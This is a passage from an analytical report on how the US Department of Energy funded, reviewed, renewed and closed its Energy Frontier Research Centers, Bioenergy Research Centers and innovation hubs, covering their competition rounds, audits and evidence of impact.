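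DOE encourages the more promising teams to submit full applications, which outside scientists review. Lewis-Burke Associates' *Agency Update* (2019) reported that in 2018 DOE received about 250 pre-applications, encouraged 100 teams to continue and made 42 awards. Only 32 centres were up for renewal, so new teams presumably sent in at least 218 of the pre-applications. They won 22 awards, or about one for every ten pre-applications. Nine of the 32 existing centres won a full new term and 11 got a short extension. Reviewers may have favoured teams they knew, but the existing centres had already won at least one competition, so their higher success rate is not surprising.

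The director of a winning centre can shift money between investigators, but the award belongs to the institution. Under the 2026 rules, a director who takes a job elsewhere cannot take the centre with them.

DOE also reviews centres partway through their terms. In 2012, panels of outside scientists found that all 46 centres had met or exceeded expectations for their first two years, according to the DOE Office of Science's 2014 fact sheet *Energy Frontier Research Centers*. The 2014 competition forced DOE to choose between them because there was not enough money for everyone, and more than half lost their funding. A review that every centre passes may help directors improve their work, but it gives DOE little help in making that choice.

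### What one battery team did

The NorthEast Center for Chemical Energy Storage ran from 2009 to 2020, first under Stony Brook and then under Binghamton University. DOE awarded it $30.3 million for its first nine years. Its director for most of that time was M. Stanley Whittingham, who shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on lithium-ion batteries. In 2016 it had 18 leading investigators at ten institutions, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Energy Frontier Research Centers Impact Report* (2017).

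One of the centre's first subjects was lithium iron phosphate, the cheap battery material that later helped bring down lithium-ion prices. Lithium moves in and out of it extremely fast, which is surprising because the material is an electrical insulator and lithium can travel through its crystals along only one dimension.

The centre's researchers showed that in very small particles, lithium can stay scattered through the whole crystal as long as the battery charges or discharges quickly. Chemists had expected a partly charged particle to separate into two regions, one full of lithium and the other empty.

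This mixed state is unstable, so researchers can easily miss it if they stop the battery and take it apart. They needed to look inside running batteries, and their measurements supported the theory. For such experiments, the centre developed AMPIX, a test cell that lets scientists study a working battery with intense X-rays from a particle accelerator. The centre then applied what it had learned to a vanadium compound that can take up two lithium atoms where most materials take one, and showed that both can go in and out repeatedly.

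Separate grants could have paid for some of this work; a 2011 theoretical paper on lithium iron phosphate, for example, had only three authors. The centre's main advantage was probably that theorists, chemists and X-ray specialists worked on the same few materials for years and shared equipment such as the AMPIX test cell. A chemist with a three-year grant would have less reason to build a test cell for everyone else. Still, companies were already selling lithium iron phosphate batteries when the centre opened, so the centre was explaining an existing product, though better than anyone had before.

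### Turnover since 2009

The table's figures up to 2022 come from the DOE Office of Science's *History*, and those for the latest completed round come from its *Department of Energy Announces $118 Million for Energy Frontier Research Centers* (2024). The number of closures in 2024 is the 18 awards that were due to end minus the seven centres that DOE kept.

| Round | New | Renewed | Two-year extension | Ended | Funded afterwards | Planned money |
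|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 46 | – | – | – | 46 | $777 million |
| 2014 | 10 | 22 | – | 24 | 32 | $400 million |
| 2016 (nuclear cleanup only) | 4 | – | – | – | 36 | $40 million |
| 2018 | 22 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 46 | $380 million |
| 2020 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 41 | $100 million |
| 2022 | 16 | 17 | 10 | 6 | 51 | $420 million |
| 2024 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 43 | $118 million |

The 2009 awards lasted five years, and full awards since then have lasted four. (DOE's current web page counts 44 centres after the 2024 round, one more than its announcement implies.)

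The 2014 contest was less harsh than it looks, because the number of centres had to fall by about a third however good they were. One-time stimulus money had covered $277 million of the first round, including the whole cost of 16 centres. Apart from that, DOE had spent $100 million a year on the program, and it planned to spend the same from 2014. DOE also chose to start ten new centres, which meant closing ten more of the old ones.

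DOE introduced the two-year extension in 2018 and gave each of 11 centres a total of about $2 million to finish its research. A full award was worth $2 million to $4 million a year. All 11 centres closed in 2020, and the two that DOE extended in 2020 closed in 2022. Gradual closure is kinder to graduate students than a sudden stop, and it probably makes it easier for DOE to end a centre's funding. In its 2026 call, DOE states that small renewals are for the "orderly closeout" of centres that do not merit long-term support.

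The main competitions of 2009, 2014 and 2018 were four or five years apart. According to Lewis-Burke Associates, DOE then wanted one every two years, to bring in new ideas and respond sooner to scientific advances and changing priorities. With two overlapping sets of four-year awards, it can start work on a new subject without cutting off centres in the middle of their terms. For example, scientists held a workshop on microelectronics after the 2018 call, and DOE could add the subject in 2020.

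Competition still allowed long-term research. Eleven of the original 46 centres lasted more than ten years, longer than DOE's usual limit for a hub. They had to defend their work at least twice in that time, and several changed their subject or name.

Losing a contest did not always end a team's DOE funding. The University of North Carolina's solar fuels EFRC closed in July 2020, the same month DOE chose the university to lead CHASE, one of the two successors to the solar fuels hub. The turnover figures therefore overstate how much the group of researchers has changed.

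The competitions also take a lot of time. In 2018, 58 teams wrote full applications and got nothing, and about 150 others had put together a team and a plan for the first stage. Some of this planning is useful to the scientists anyway. But a successful director wins only four years of funding, and has to start writing the next application well before it runs out.

### The 2026 contest

DOE opened its latest competition in February 2026, with applications due on July 1. It offers $352 million over four years, and each centre would get $3 million to $4.5 million a year. In the 2022 competition, centres could get $2 million to $4 million a year, according to HigherGov's *Energy Frontier Research Centers*.

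DOE expects to pay each centre an average of $4 million a year, which would cover about 22 centres. But 35 awards run out in 2026 (the 33 full awards from 2022 and the two extensions from 2024). Even if no new team wins an award, about 13 centres would have to close unless DOE gives some of them smaller closing awards. DOE seems to be moving towards fewer, larger centres.

The choice of topics will also determine some of the outcomes. The list includes critical minerals, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence for materials research, but solar energy has no topic of its own. The topic on complex chemical systems excludes projects mainly about producing hydrogen. Existing centres focused on solar energy or hydrogen production would have to present their work under another topic.

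DOE does not appear to have announced the winners yet. Only $88 million of the money comes from the 2026 budget, according to DOE Office of Science's *Energy Department Announces $352 Million for Energy Frontier Research Centers* (2026). The other $264 million depends on later appropriations, beginning with the 2027 budget, which is not yet settled.

### What the centres produced

By June 2014, the 46 original centres had about 850 senior investigators and an estimated 2,000 other researchers, many of them part-time. They had published more than 5,400 papers, including over 215 in *Science* and *Nature*. They had applied for about 280 American patents and granted about 70 licences. Nearly 1,000 of their students and staff had moved to other jobs, about half of them in industry.

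By March 2026, DOE had counted over 17,000 papers, 780 patent applications and 270 patents from all 107 centres. More than 6,200 students and postdoctoral researchers had trained in the program.

The first round of EFRCs cost $777 million and produced 5,400 papers, or about $144,000 per paper. The battery hub spent $240 million and published a little over 1,000 papers, or nearly $240,000 per paper. This difference doesn't show that the EFRCs were better value, because the hub also had to build prototypes, and a prototype that takes three years and fails may produce one paper or none.

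The figure is not much use for comparing EFRCs with each other either. Papers appear long after the money is spent, so a count made in June 2014 misses much of the last year's work. Scientists often credit several grants in one paper, and each program can count it. A team can raise its total by dividing its results among more papers. The figure also leaves out people and equipment, although AMPIX may have been more useful to battery research than many of the papers that used it.

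Citation counts help a little, but they depend heavily on a paper's age. In 2016, the Center for Electrochemical Energy Science, a battery EFRC at Argonne, listed its most important papers for the DOE Office of Science. One from 2012 had 517 citations and one from 2016 had a single citation, but that difference is almost no evidence of which paper was better.

The bigger problem is that these scientists would have published without the program. The first-round figures work out to about 1.3 papers per senior investigator per year, which someone who runs a laboratory could easily publish on ordinary grants. DOE needs to know how much the centres added, and it can't work that out from its totals.

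The competitions would allow a fairer test. DOE could compare what members of the teams that narrowly won in 2018 and those that narrowly lost did over the next eight years. Many of the losers will have found other grants for similar work, so the comparison would help show what a centre adds over those grants. Besides counting papers, reviewers could check whether the winners solved problems that required several kinds of expertise, which is what DOE created the centres to do.

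### Papers or use

Critics could object that the programme rewards papers over practical use, and its rules partly support this objection. The 2026 call forbids applicants to propose applied research or technology development. DOE may reject an application without scientific review if it deals with a company's current products or its customers' current needs. General Electric was the only company to lead a centre in the first round, and DOE did not renew that centre in 2014. Universities and national laboratories won all 42 awards in 2018.

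The natural reply is that BES pays for basic science and others are supposed to develop the results. This has sometimes worked. At the Argonne battery EFRC, researchers wrapped tiny silicon particles in graphene, a very thin form of carbon. The material held more than 1,000 milliamp-hours of charge per gram, compared with 372 for graphite, the usual material for a battery's negative electrode. A graduate student from the centre co-founded a company, SiNode Systems, to develop the material for electric cars, so the EFRC did not have to become a development project. The company raised $6.5 million from a DOE prize, federal small-business grants, a carmakers' consortium and private investors.

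It is hard to know how common such cases are. DOE says that 135 companies have "benefited" from EFRC research, but that can mean very different things. The Argonne centre named four companies in its own account. SiNode grew out of the centre's research, but the other three companies were older than the centre. Two of them were testing its materials, and the third was helping it to prepare new ones.

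Counts of patents and companies also leave out some of the value of basic research. Any manufacturer could read the explanation of lithium iron phosphate and use it without a licence, and DOE would never hear about it. The patent figures therefore probably understate how useful the centres are. But nobody in the program is responsible for making sure that industry uses a result, and a director who spent a year on that would be taking time from the research the centre needs to win the next competition.

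## Bioenergy Research Centers and funding sustained since 2007

DOE has funded Bioenergy Research Centers (BRCs) for longer than any of its other new kinds of research team. It chose three in 2007 to do the research needed to make cheap ethanol from inedible plants. The three institutions that led them still lead centres, and the University of Illinois has led a fourth since 2017. Over four funding terms, DOE has offered the program about $1.8 billion, several times what it offered for either batteries or solar fuels.

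Production of cheap ethanol never reached the scale Congress and DOE had hoped for, and in 2016 DOE dropped it from the centres' aims. The quality of the research probably helped the original institutions keep their funding, but the program as a whole seems to have lasted mainly because DOE could change the target fuel and still use most of the research.

### The report and the workshop behind the centres

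In the early 2000s, DOE's Genomes to Life program studied the genes of microbes and plants. Its managers wanted to build, one after another, four facilities for outside scientists to use. One would produce proteins, another would image the molecular machines in cells, a third would measure the proteins in microbes, and the fourth would model communities of microbes.

In February 2006, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, severely criticized this plan, according to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board. The committee recommended four research institutes instead, each working on an energy problem from beginning to end, and suggested advanced biofuels as one of the topics. Under the original plan, a scientist who wanted a better fuel would have carried samples from one facility to the next, and nobody would have been responsible for the fuel.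 An institute could hire people for every step, which is also what Steven Chu later wanted from the hubs.

DOE had meanwhile held a workshop in December 2005 on what stood in the way of making ethanol from cellulose, the main material in plant stems and wood. The workshop's report became a roadmap for most or all of the teams that answered DOE's call for centres in August 2006. DOE announced three winners in June 2007:

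- BioEnergy Science Center, led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory
- Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center, led by the University of Wisconsin-Madison
- Joint BioEnergy Institute, led by Berkeley Lab.

The three centres started with very similar goals because they shared a roadmap, though they differed in their physical layout. House appropriators later objected to this kind of overlap when DOE asked for a battery hub. Bioenergy had a fair case for overlap, since nobody knew which crop, treatment or microbe would work best. After the awards, the centres worked together to refine each centre's focus.

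### From a crop to a fuel

Most American ethanol comes from corn kernels, whose starch breaks down easily into sugar. The rest of the plant also contains a lot of sugar, but it is locked in the cell walls. DOE judged the centres on three steps for using that sugar: growing a suitable crop, breaking down its cell walls and turning the sugars into fuel.

The crops include poplar trees and switchgrass, a tall prairie grass. They should grow quickly, with little water or fertilizer, on land poorly suited to food crops. Ideally, their cell walls should be easy to break down.

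A cell wall has three main ingredients. Cellulose consists of long chains of the sugar glucose, packed into tight fibres. Hemicellulose has shorter, branched chains of several different sugars. Lignin is a tough substance that binds the other two together and protects them from microbes. A fuel maker typically loosens this structure with heat and chemicals, then adds enzymes that cut the chains into separate sugars.

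Microbes then ferment the sugars. Ordinary brewer's yeast ferments glucose well but cannot ferment xylose, often the main sugar in hemicellulose. The chemical treatment also leaves by-products that poison the microbes.

A change that helps at one step can cause harm at another. A harsher treatment may release more sugar but also more toxic by-products. A plant with less lignin is easier to break down but may grow badly, because lignin keeps it upright. This is a good reason to put plant scientists, chemists and microbiologists in one centre, much as the solar fuels hub had to choose its catalysts and semiconductors together.

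All three centres worked on the whole chain. Oak Ridge concentrated on why cell walls resist breakdown, while Berkeley put more effort into redesigning microbes to make new fuels. Wisconsin also studied how energy crops affect the land they grow on.

### What the centres found

The Department of Energy's *Bioenergy Research Centers* (2016), which invited bids for the third term, lists six breakthroughs from the centres and the department's related research. The most useful for growing crops was probably the finding that scientists can genetically alter a plant's lignin to make the cell wall easier to break down while keeping the plant viable. Researchers also identified hundreds of plant genes and worked out how they help build cell walls.

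Two other advances were better chemical treatments for breaking down plant matter and the discovery of microbes and enzymes that break it down more efficiently. A fifth combined breakdown and fermentation. Researchers showed that a microbe that digests cellulose could also produce ethanol or another fuel, so a factory could do both jobs in one tank and buy fewer enzymes, or none. The last advance was engineering microbes and plants to make many fuels besides ethanol, or chemicals one step away from a fuel.

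These are real advances, but DOE gave no yields or costs for any of them. It described the one-tank method as "proof-of-concept" and wrote that companies could adapt the new treatments to lower their costs, but did not report that any had. For a program meant to produce a cheap fuel, the most informative figure would be the estimated cost per gallon at the start and end of each term. Without it, we can tell that the centres solved scientific problems but not how much closer they brought the fuel to market.

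Newer results are less tied to any particular fuel. The Oak Ridge team developed a way to add several genes at once to both soft-stemmed and woody plants. It also built CatPred, an AI model that uses an enzyme's sequence and three-dimensional structure to predict how fast the enzyme works. The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* presents CatPred as a step towards simulating whole cells. Both tools could help with almost any product made by plants or microbes.

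### What happened to cellulosic ethanol

In 2007, the year the centres began, Congress passed a law calling for 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel in 2022. For a while the industry seemed to be making progress toward that target. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board reported in early 2014 that several commercial-scale plants were running and more were due to open that year. It saw this as a reason to give industry a say in the centres' future.

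The industry then shrank almost to nothing. Abengoa, POET-DSM and DuPont opened large American plants in 2014 and 2015, and all three had stopped commercial production by 2020. Straw and corn stalks turned out to be difficult to handle in bulk. The price of oil also more than halved between mid-2014 and early 2016. Corn ethanol already made up about 10% of most American gasoline, which left little room for a more expensive version of the same chemical.

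The centres deserve little of the blame for this, because they did early research and did not design the plants. By 2014 they had also begun to move from ethanol to other chemicals and to "drop-in" fuels, which work in existing engines and pipelines.

DOE made the change official in 2016, when its call for bids asked for liquid fuels from nonfood crops "other than ethanol". It also asked for "bioproducts", meaning chemicals other than drugs that could replace those made from oil or natural gas. Much of what the centres had learned about ethanol would apply to the new products, so DOE presented the change as building on success. But the market for cellulosic ethanol was also failing at the time.

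The change was easier than the solar fuels hub's move from hydrogen to carbon dioxide. A centre needs a good crop and a cheap way to get sugar out of it whatever the final product, so the first two steps stayed much the same and only the microbes in the third had to make something different.

Chemistry helps explain the interest in products other than fuel. A kilogram of glucose can yield at most about 510 grams of ethanol, because the rest of its weight leaves as carbon dioxide. For a hydrocarbon such as jet fuel, the limit is about 310 grams. The two limits are similar in energy terms, because the hydrocarbon holds more energy per kilogram. But a gallon of jet fuel still takes at least 10 kilograms of sugar, and real processes need more because none reaches the limit. If sugar costs 20 cents a kilogram, the minimum amount alone costs about $2 per gallon of fuel. Many industrial chemicals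 sell for far more per kilogram than fuel does, so a company can afford to make them less efficiently.

The program still includes fuel research. The Center for Bioenergy Innovation, which Oak Ridge now leads, is working on jet fuel from nonfood crops. Jet fuel is a sensible market because batteries are replacing gasoline in cars but are much too heavy for long flights.

### Four terms of funding

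The table shows DOE's planned spending in each term. The figures for the latest term come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces $590 Million To Increase Bioenergy Research* (2023).

| Term began | Centres | Planned money | Planned total | How DOE chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3 | $10 million each at the start, then $25 million each a year | $405 million | Open competition |
| 2012 | 3 | $25 million each a year | $375 million | Outside review of existing centres |
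| 2017 | 4 | $89 million a year in all | $445 million | Open competition |
| 2023 | 4 | $110 million in the first year, then up to $120 million a year | $590 million | Outside review of existing centres |

DOE has alternated between competitions and reviews. A centre that wins a competition has so far kept its funding for about ten years, as long as a renewed hub, and can then compete for more. Its funding is therefore more secure than that of an EFRC, which has to compete with new applicants every four or five years.

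In the 2017 competition, existing centres had to apply on the same terms as new applicants. The Wisconsin and Berkeley centres won again, Oak Ridge won with a new centre, the Center for Bioenergy Innovation, and the University of Illinois took the additional place with the Center for Advanced Bioenergy and Bioproducts Innovation. DOE now had as many institutes as the National Research Council's committee had recommended eleven years earlier. But the budget grew more slowly than the number of centres, so average funding per centre fell from $25 million to about $22 million a year.

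The 2023 renewal raised funding to $27.5 million per center for the first year, according to Berkeley Lab (2023). But consumer prices had risen by nearly half since 2007, so this bought about a quarter less than the original $25 million had.

### The competition planned for 2027

The current awards run through fiscal year 2027. In its budget request for that year, DOE plans to keep funding the centres while their teams enter a "re-competition" for the next term. It does not appear to have opened the competition yet. Last time, DOE published the call in March 2016, and the centres would be nearly in full operation by January 2018, 22 months later. On that schedule, a competition that opened in January 2027 would produce working centres in late 2028, about a year after the current awards end, so DOE would probably have to extend those awards to avoid a gap.

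The size of the next round is also in doubt. The centres share a budget line, Genomic Science, with DOE's other research on the genes of plants and microbes. That line had $340.9 million in 2025. For 2026 the administration requested $166.5 million and wrote in DOE's *FY 2026 Biological and Environmental Research Budget Request* that the centres would "downsize teams and reduce efforts". Congress provided $260.4 million. The request for 2027 is $136.1 million.

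If the four centres received the full $120 million that DOE mentioned in 2023, only about $16 million would be left for everything else, including a new project to build synthetic plant chromosomes. The centres would therefore almost certainly get less. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Requests Increased DOE Funding in FY27* (2026) asked Congress to give the centres the full $120 million.

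House appropriators have again proposed much more than the administration for Biological Systems Science, the larger program that includes Genomic Science. Their bill has $394.9 million (Villafranca 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*), while the administration asked for $271.5 million. The program had $405 million in 2026.

### Why the centres lasted

One explanation is that the centres kept producing good science. Outside reviewers approved them in 2012 and 2023, and the three lead institutions beat any competing applicants in 2017. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, which found some of the hubs weak, called the BRCs a good example of doing science under proper project management.

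Long funding also suits bioenergy research because the crops grow slowly. Switchgrass usually takes about three years to reach full yield, and poplar takes longer. A team that alters a plant's lignin may have time for only one proper field trial in a five-year project, but in ten years it can grow the plant outdoors, find out how well its cell walls break down and try again.

But good reviews can't fully explain why the program survived. Reviewers also passed all 46 of the original EFRCs, and DOE closed more than half of them two years later. DOE had already decided to spend about $89 million a year on bioenergy centres before the 2017 competition began, so the competition only determined who would get the money. The decision to fund centres at all depended on whether DOE still thought their purpose worthwhile.

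That purpose has been easy to adapt. In its original management plan, DOE said it would judge the centres on scientific progress in the three steps and set no price for the fuel, so they could not miss a target as the battery hub did. In 2023 DOE stressed greenhouse gases and rural jobs, and in its 2027 request it stresses biotechnology, AI and secure domestic supplies of useful materials. The Berkeley centre has also helped to develop a method for turning mixed plastic waste into a biodegradable plastic, work that has little to do with growing crops for fuel.

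I put more weight on the adaptable aim, because a program held to the goal of making cheap cellulosic ethanol would have been hard to defend by 2017, however good its biology was.

 

This flexibility makes it hard to tell when the centres have finished or failed. The advisory board recommended in 2014 that DOE follow the results of its large centres for five to ten years after their funding ended, to see whether they had changed an industry. The bioenergy program has never reached the end of its funding. DOE described the 2023 renewal as "the culmination" of the centres' research, but three years later it was planning the competition for a fifth term.

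## How the department reviewed, renewed and ended its centres

DOE gives each of its centres an end date and can change a centre's leaders, plans or budget before then. BES used this power on the solar fuels hub, where a new director took over in 2013 after critical reviews. But DOE does not appear to have closed any hub early as a result of a review. Only the buildings hub lost its funding partway through a term, and Congress made that cut. When the battery and solar fuels hubs finished their first terms, DOE asked each for a renewal proposal and did not let anyone else apply.

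In 2014 a task force recommended tougher reviews, slower starts and endings for centres, and a check on results years after funding ended. DOE took much of this advice but seems never to have done the later check, so it is hard to say which centres changed an industry.

### How BES watched its centres

The most detailed public account of the process comes from committees of visitors, groups of scientists who inspect BES's files for its advisory committee every few years. Two of their reports cover both the hubs and the EFRCs: the Basic Energy Sciences Advisory Committee's *Committee of Visitors Review Report 2013-2016* (2017) and *Committee of Visitors Review Report 2017-2020* (2020). The visitors read proposals and reviews that DOE keeps private. They are not complete outsiders, because BES staff help to choose them and ten of the fifteen academics in the 2016 group had BES funding. Their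 reports are therefore better evidence of how BES ran its reviews than of whether the research was worth the money.

A new hub had a management review in its first year. After that, outside experts reviewed it every year and wrote several pages each on its science and management. The hub also sent BES quarterly and annual reports, and its managers spoke to BES at least once a month. BES measured progress mainly against milestones in the hub's project plan.

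An EFRC had fewer reviews. One panel looked at its management soon after it opened, and another judged its science after about two years, usually along with that of two other centres on related subjects. The EFRC also filed an annual report.

After each review, BES sent the centre's director a letter. The director could ignore the letter's recommendations but had to respond to its "action items". Six of the ten EFRCs that opened in 2014 received action items after their management review. In 2013 the battery hub received three and had 30 days to respond.

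This oversight produced a lot of paperwork. The solar fuels hub's annual reports ran to more than 300 pages, much of it apparently repeated from the year before, and its project plan for 2013 listed 750 tasks. The battery hub wrote about 75 pages every quarter. The 2016 Committee of Visitors asked for shorter reports, and DOE Basic Energy Sciences agreed in its *BES Response to the Report of the BESAC Committee of Visitors* (2017), but the 2020 committee had to ask again.

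Still, the reviews changed what the hubs did. By the solar fuels hub's third year, reviewers and BES thought it was taking too few risks and relying on conventional materials. Under its new director, the hub moved to more innovative work, and BES began to demand clear milestones and self-assessments. The battery hub created its short research "sprints" in response to comments from an annual review. These corrections were useful, although the solar fuels hub was about halfway through its first term before it changed course.

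Reviewers also need to know what a centre has promised, and that was sometimes unclear. BES usually gave a winning EFRC about 75% of the money it had asked for, and the director then had to drop part of the plan. The 2020 visitors found no record of these negotiations in BES's files. Without such a record, a later reviewer can't easily tell whether a centre missed a goal or agreed with BES to abandon it. In its *Basic Energy Sciences (BES) Response to the Report* (2021), BES promised to keep these records.

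### The 2013 audit

DOE's Office of Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, examined the first three hubs between June 2012 and September 2013 for its report *The Department of Energy's Energy Innovation Hubs* (2013). The auditors visited all three hubs and checked how DOE had selected them. The hubs had recorded more than 53,000 transactions worth $88 million, and the auditors traced 292 payments, worth nearly $17 million, back to the invoices. They chose this sample by judgment rather than at random, so they could not estimate the errors in the rest.

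They found the program generally satisfactory. DOE had selected the hubs through a rigorous review and approved their management plans, and the hubs reported that they were meeting their goals on time.

The auditors complained mainly about meals and meetings. In 18 months the buildings hub had paid for 52 working lunches and for refreshments on 48 other occasions. The solar fuels hub had spent $123,808 on two annual meetings for everyone in the hub. The Office of Science reasonably defended these meetings, saying that a hub split between two sites needs its researchers to meet. The meals and meetings the auditors questioned cost about $261,000 in total, or 0.3% of the $88 million. Two hubs returned a total of $14,933.

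The auditors also looked for the certificates in which reviewers declare no conflict of interest. The Office of Nuclear Energy could not find certificates for four people who had helped to select the reactor hub. The Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy had none for its own employees and was missing three from outside reviewers of the buildings hub. The auditors saw no sign of an actual conflict. The nuclear office asked its four people to sign new certificates, but this was years too late to keep a biased reviewer off the panel.

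Of the three offices, only Nuclear Energy had set performance measures for its hub under a federal law on government performance. This gap is more important, but it appears only in an appendix.

This helps explain why the auditors were generally satisfied with the hubs three months after a Senate committee recommended closing one for lack of clear deliverables. The auditors mostly tested whether DOE had followed its rules, and they relied on the hubs' own reports to judge progress. A hub can select its staff and pay its bills correctly and still have goals so vague that no one could show it had missed them.

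The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, does not appear to have examined the hubs as a group. GAO's *Research and Development* covers the same three DOE offices but is about how they oversee research spending in general.

### What the 2014 task force found

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board set up its task force just as the audit was ending. The members heard from the directors of all the hubs and BRCs, and in March 2014 they endorsed all four of DOE's new forms of funding. They thought the EFRCs and ARPA-E were the right size for exploratory work and were progressing as planned, although no outside body had yet reviewed ARPA-E.

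The task force found progress less clear at the larger centres, the BRCs "and especially the Hubs". It considered the BRCs and some hubs good examples and other hubs weaker, but did not rank them. It attributed the problems partly to DOE, whose offices had enforced project management unevenly and had not always defined success. It also found that universities had difficulty adapting to leading big projects.

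The task force wanted the size of an award to depend on the risk, with DOE giving speculative ideas small sums at first and more money as they passed reviews. It thought a hub made sense only if scientists and companies expected a breakthrough within five to ten years. The solar fuels hub would have struggled to pass this test because there was no solar fuels industry to consult.

For the hubs that DOE did fund, the task force recommended a ten-year plan with a serious review at five years and closing terms known from the start. It also recommended a review midway through each five-year term. The first midterm review could end the hub or change its budget, and the second would assess whether DOE still needed the hub and what should happen to its work afterwards. Budgets would rise and fall gradually, because the task force considered it "wasteful" to force a new hub to spend a fixed sum every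 year from the start. Each hub also needed a respected scientist on site who could manage the project as well as the research, a formal breakdown of the tasks, and a procedure for changing them.

The task force gave DOE more credit than it deserved by citing the cut to the buildings hub as an example of what a midterm review could do.

For the end of a hub's first term, DOE was considering four options, and the task force endorsed them all:

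- full renewal for five years at about $20 million to $25 million a year
- partial renewal, with fewer tasks and less money or a shorter term
- a phased ending
- moving some of the work into DOE's ordinary programs.

DOE has dealt with its hubs in at least three ways. It fully renewed the battery hub at $24 million a year, partially renewed the solar fuels hub, and moved the buildings hub into ordinary programs.

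### Which advice DOE took

| Advice from the task force | What DOE did |
|---|---|
| Consult scientists and industry before choosing a hub's subject | BES held a workshop before renewing the battery hub and a meeting of experts before the 2020 solar fuels contest |
| Hold midterm reviews that can end a hub | BES reviewed its hubs every year, but does not appear to have ended one early |
| Start and end gradually | BES asked the solar fuels hub for a plan to wind down, and gives some EFRCs small closing awards |
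| Require a strong leader and good project management | BES made management a criterion for selection and reviews it early |
| Vary the size of hubs, for example from $15 million to $30 million a year | BES went lower, to $8 million a year for the solar fuels centre CHASE |
| Fund several hubs on one subject where useful | DOE chose two for solar fuels in 2020 and two for batteries in 2024 |
| Reconsider the need for a hub after ten years | BES ended both of its original hubs and selected successors |
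| Track results for 5 to 10 years after funding ends | BES requires a final report at the end of each award, but no later tracking appears to exist |

BES also deserves some of the credit. It had already replaced the solar fuels director, for example, and had asked for strong management when it invited bids for the battery hub in 2012.

BES applied the ten-year limit more strictly than the task force, which would have allowed an extension if DOE reassessed its need for the hub. The 2016 visitors described a "sunset clause" that ruled out a second renewal, and they hoped BES would find a way around it. In effect it did, since both lead institutions won new awards.

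### Should a hub have to compete again?

DOE's Hubs Leadership Council, a group of its senior managers, opposed opening a hub's full program to competition after five years. According to the task force, the council argued that a hub takes a long time to build and needs a large investment in people and equipment. It also wanted to set the bar for renewal "extremely high".

Starting again does set research back. The battery hub needed almost two years just to choose its prototype directions, and a replacement team might have spent much of its term catching up. Staff who expect to lose their jobs in a contest may also leave before it is over. But the managers who made this argument were not neutral, because they would have had to run the contest and explain why a hub they had supervised needed replacing.

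BES used similar reasoning when it closed the 2015 solar fuels renewal to other teams. It accepted that the hub's first five years had been less productive than BES wanted, but cited substantial progress in the last two and the money and time already invested. The recent progress is a good reason to continue, but the past spending matters only if a new team could not use what the money had bought, such as the automated equipment for testing catalysts.

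Keeping rivals out also meant that fewer people examined the proposal. The table uses figures from the two groups of visitors.

| Decision | Open to other teams? | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Battery hub, 2012 | Yes; ten teams applied and five met the requirements | 11 to 13 for each proposal, except one with 8 |
| Solar fuels renewal, 2015 | No | 6 |
| Battery renewal, 2018 | No | 5 |
| Solar fuels successors, 2020 | Yes | 12 for each proposal |

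The two closed renewals were worth $195 million. The solar fuels panel met two weeks after the proposal was due on December 29. The renewed hub was going to concentrate on carbon dioxide, but none of the six reviewers specialized in converting it to fuel, and two specialists had declined to take part. All five reviewers of the battery renewal were American, and none came from industry. BES could have fixed these faults without inviting other teams to compete. But even with more reviewers, a panel could only have judged whether the proposal was good enough, because it had no other proposal to compare it with.

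BES also helped shape the battery proposal before the reviewers saw it. The 2020 visitors wondered whether this had "blurred the line between management and oversight", but after talking to BES they accepted that the renewal was a joint effort. BES's help probably improved the plan, but it also gave BES a stake in a proposal it then had to judge.

The task force's reasoning about cost also explains why EFRCs have to compete for renewal. Closing a centre that costs $3 million a year is a smaller loss than closing a Hub, and many teams could replace it. The task force wanted all EFRC renewals to be competitive. Its main worry was that DOE judged all the proposals at once (229 in 2014), which used up the supply of reviewers without conflicts of interest. BES later added the pre-application stage to reduce the load.

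Congress wrote this difference into law in the *Department of Energy Research and Innovation Act* (2018). An EFRC gets four years and may then reapply "on a competitive, merit-reviewed basis", according to Justia's *sec 18641*. DOE can also close an underperforming centre before its term ends. A hub gets up to five years, and DOE may renew it after "a rigorous merit review", according to the version published by Counsel Stack. The renewal clause does not mention competitors.

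The 2020 solar fuels contest suggests that competition is less destructive than the council feared. Many of the old hub's researchers joined LiSA, and the contest still made room for CHASE. But applicants had only five weeks between the call and the pre-application deadline, and the visitors worried that this favoured the most experienced teams. The existing team may therefore have had an unfair advantage.

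DOE could expose a hub to some competition at five years, without a full contest, by inviting two-page outlines from other teams. It would ask for full proposals only if an outline looked clearly better than the hub's own plan. Few teams might submit one if they expected the hub to win, but even a handful would give reviewers something to compare with the hub's plan.

### The missing evidence on long-term impact

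The task force warned that papers and patent applications were not enough to judge a program meant to transform an industry. It wanted DOE to count new companies, products on the market and graduates working in energy, and to ask industry leaders which technologies had been valuable. It also wanted DOE to start building a common system right away, because such effects can take decades.

BES adopted a smaller version of this idea. Each hub had to write a final summary of its impact in plain language, as the 2016 visitors had asked. The battery hub wrote one for its first term. These summaries are useful, but each hub is judging itself, and it does so when its award ends, before most products could have reached the market.

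DOE could have made several of the later checks by now, since the buildings hub closed about ten years ago, the reactor hub in 2020 and the solar fuels hub in 2021. No public evaluation appears to cover the years after any of them closed. A section of the 2018 law requires DOE to send Congress detailed evaluations of its hubs and research centres every four years, but that section does not require DOE to track centres that have closed.

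It is also unclear how the centres compare with similar ones abroad. In 2017 BES promised to make international standing part of its hub reviews. Three years later, the visitors had no good data for a comparison and suggested that the advisory committee reconsider whether to ask visitors for one. BES passed the suggestion to the Office of Science. The DOE Office of Science's *BES Committees of Visitors* archive lists no later report on the hubs or EFRCs, so the visitors seem to have published nothing on the battery hub's last years or the successors' work.

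ARPA-E has better records. In August 2026 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a review of the agency. Hiar (2026), in *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, reported that ARPA-E had given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects. These led to at least 173 companies, which raised $15.2 billion from private investors. The figures give critics and supporters some evidence to debate, but they don't show how many of the companies would have existed without ARPA-E.

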